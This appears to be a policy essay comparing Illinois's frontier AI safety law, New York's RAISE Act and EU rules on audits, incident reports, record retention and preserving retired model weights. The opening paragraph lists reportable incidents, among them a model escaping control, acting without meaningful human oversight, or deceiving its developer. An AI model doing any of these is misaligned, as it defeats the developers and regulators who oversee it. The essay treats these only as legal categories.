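Illinois developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make certain weapons, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A badly designed water program fits none of these descriptions, even if it damages many pipes. Developers must also report certain injuries after a theft of model weights and some cases of a model deceiving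 its developer.

The Act requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. If the developer retired the model in January 2030, it would have to keep the report until January 2035. Someone investigating a fault found in 2033 could therefore still consult the report. But if the model wrote a program on its last day and a fault took five years to appear, the duty to keep the report would end just as an investigation began. The Act does not require developers to keep the model itself or records of the work it did.

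New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of the amended New York law. Unlike Illinois, New York does not require an annual independent audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that both laws concentrate on the most severe harms and that only each state's attorney general can enforce them. People harmed by a model's work would have to sue under other laws.

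| Rule | Could it detect a fault that takes five years to show? | Could it help trace the fault to a retired model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU monitoring | Possibly, if the plan looks for slow damage and continues after retirement | Yes, if the monitoring data still exist |
| EU incident reports | Only after someone notices harm and suspects the system | Yes, if the supplier still has the system |
| EU record keeping | No | Partly, with ten years of design documents but perhaps only six months of logs |
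| Illinois audits | Probably not | A little, through the audit report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Only for a few extreme kinds of harm | Little, except in a reported incident |

The American laws aim to prevent disasters from the most powerful models, so it would be unfair to judge them by whether they catch slow engineering faults. The EU's monitoring duty comes closer to catching such faults, but none of these rules has been in use long enough for anyone to know how well it works.

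### Whether such duties slow useful work

Companies have to pay for audits, reports and monitoring, and some may delay a product or decide not to sell it. The EU says in its own amendment that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected. Skadden notes that Illinois passed its law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, and describes the US state laws as a growing patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine instead sees a common model emerging, which would make it cheaper to comply in several states at once.

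The objection is strongest against caps and compulsory waiting, which keep good work out of use along with bad. It is much weaker against keeping records, because a company can release its product on the same day whether it stores the logs for six months or ten years. Long storage has other drawbacks, since logs may contain personal information and a large archive attracts thieves. For the water system, a supplier could keep a compact record of pressure changes and delete everything else.

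### Firms that no longer exist

A ten-year duty does little if the company that owes it closes after four years. The EU rules partly address this by requiring member states to decide how design documents will remain available when a provider goes bankrupt or stops trading. Keeping the documents available may help investigators find other systems with the same fault, but it doesn't pay for repairs.

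French building insurance also keeps money available after a builder stops trading, because the builder pays for the cover while in business and the insurer remains responsible afterwards. It gives the insurer a reason to inspect the work before agreeing to cover it. But insurance works best when faults occur independently. If thousands of firms use designs from one model, a single fault could produce more claims than any insurer expected. Insurers could respond by limiting how much work from one model they cover, which would act as a private cap on the stock of unproven work.

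Investigators may also need the retired model. With a working copy, they could repeat the old task fifty times and see how often the model makes the same mistake, which would help them decide how much of its other work to check. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. That promise would end if the company closed, which is when outsiders might most need the copy. A law could require developers to deposit weights with an independent body, but that body would have to protect powerful models from theft for many years.
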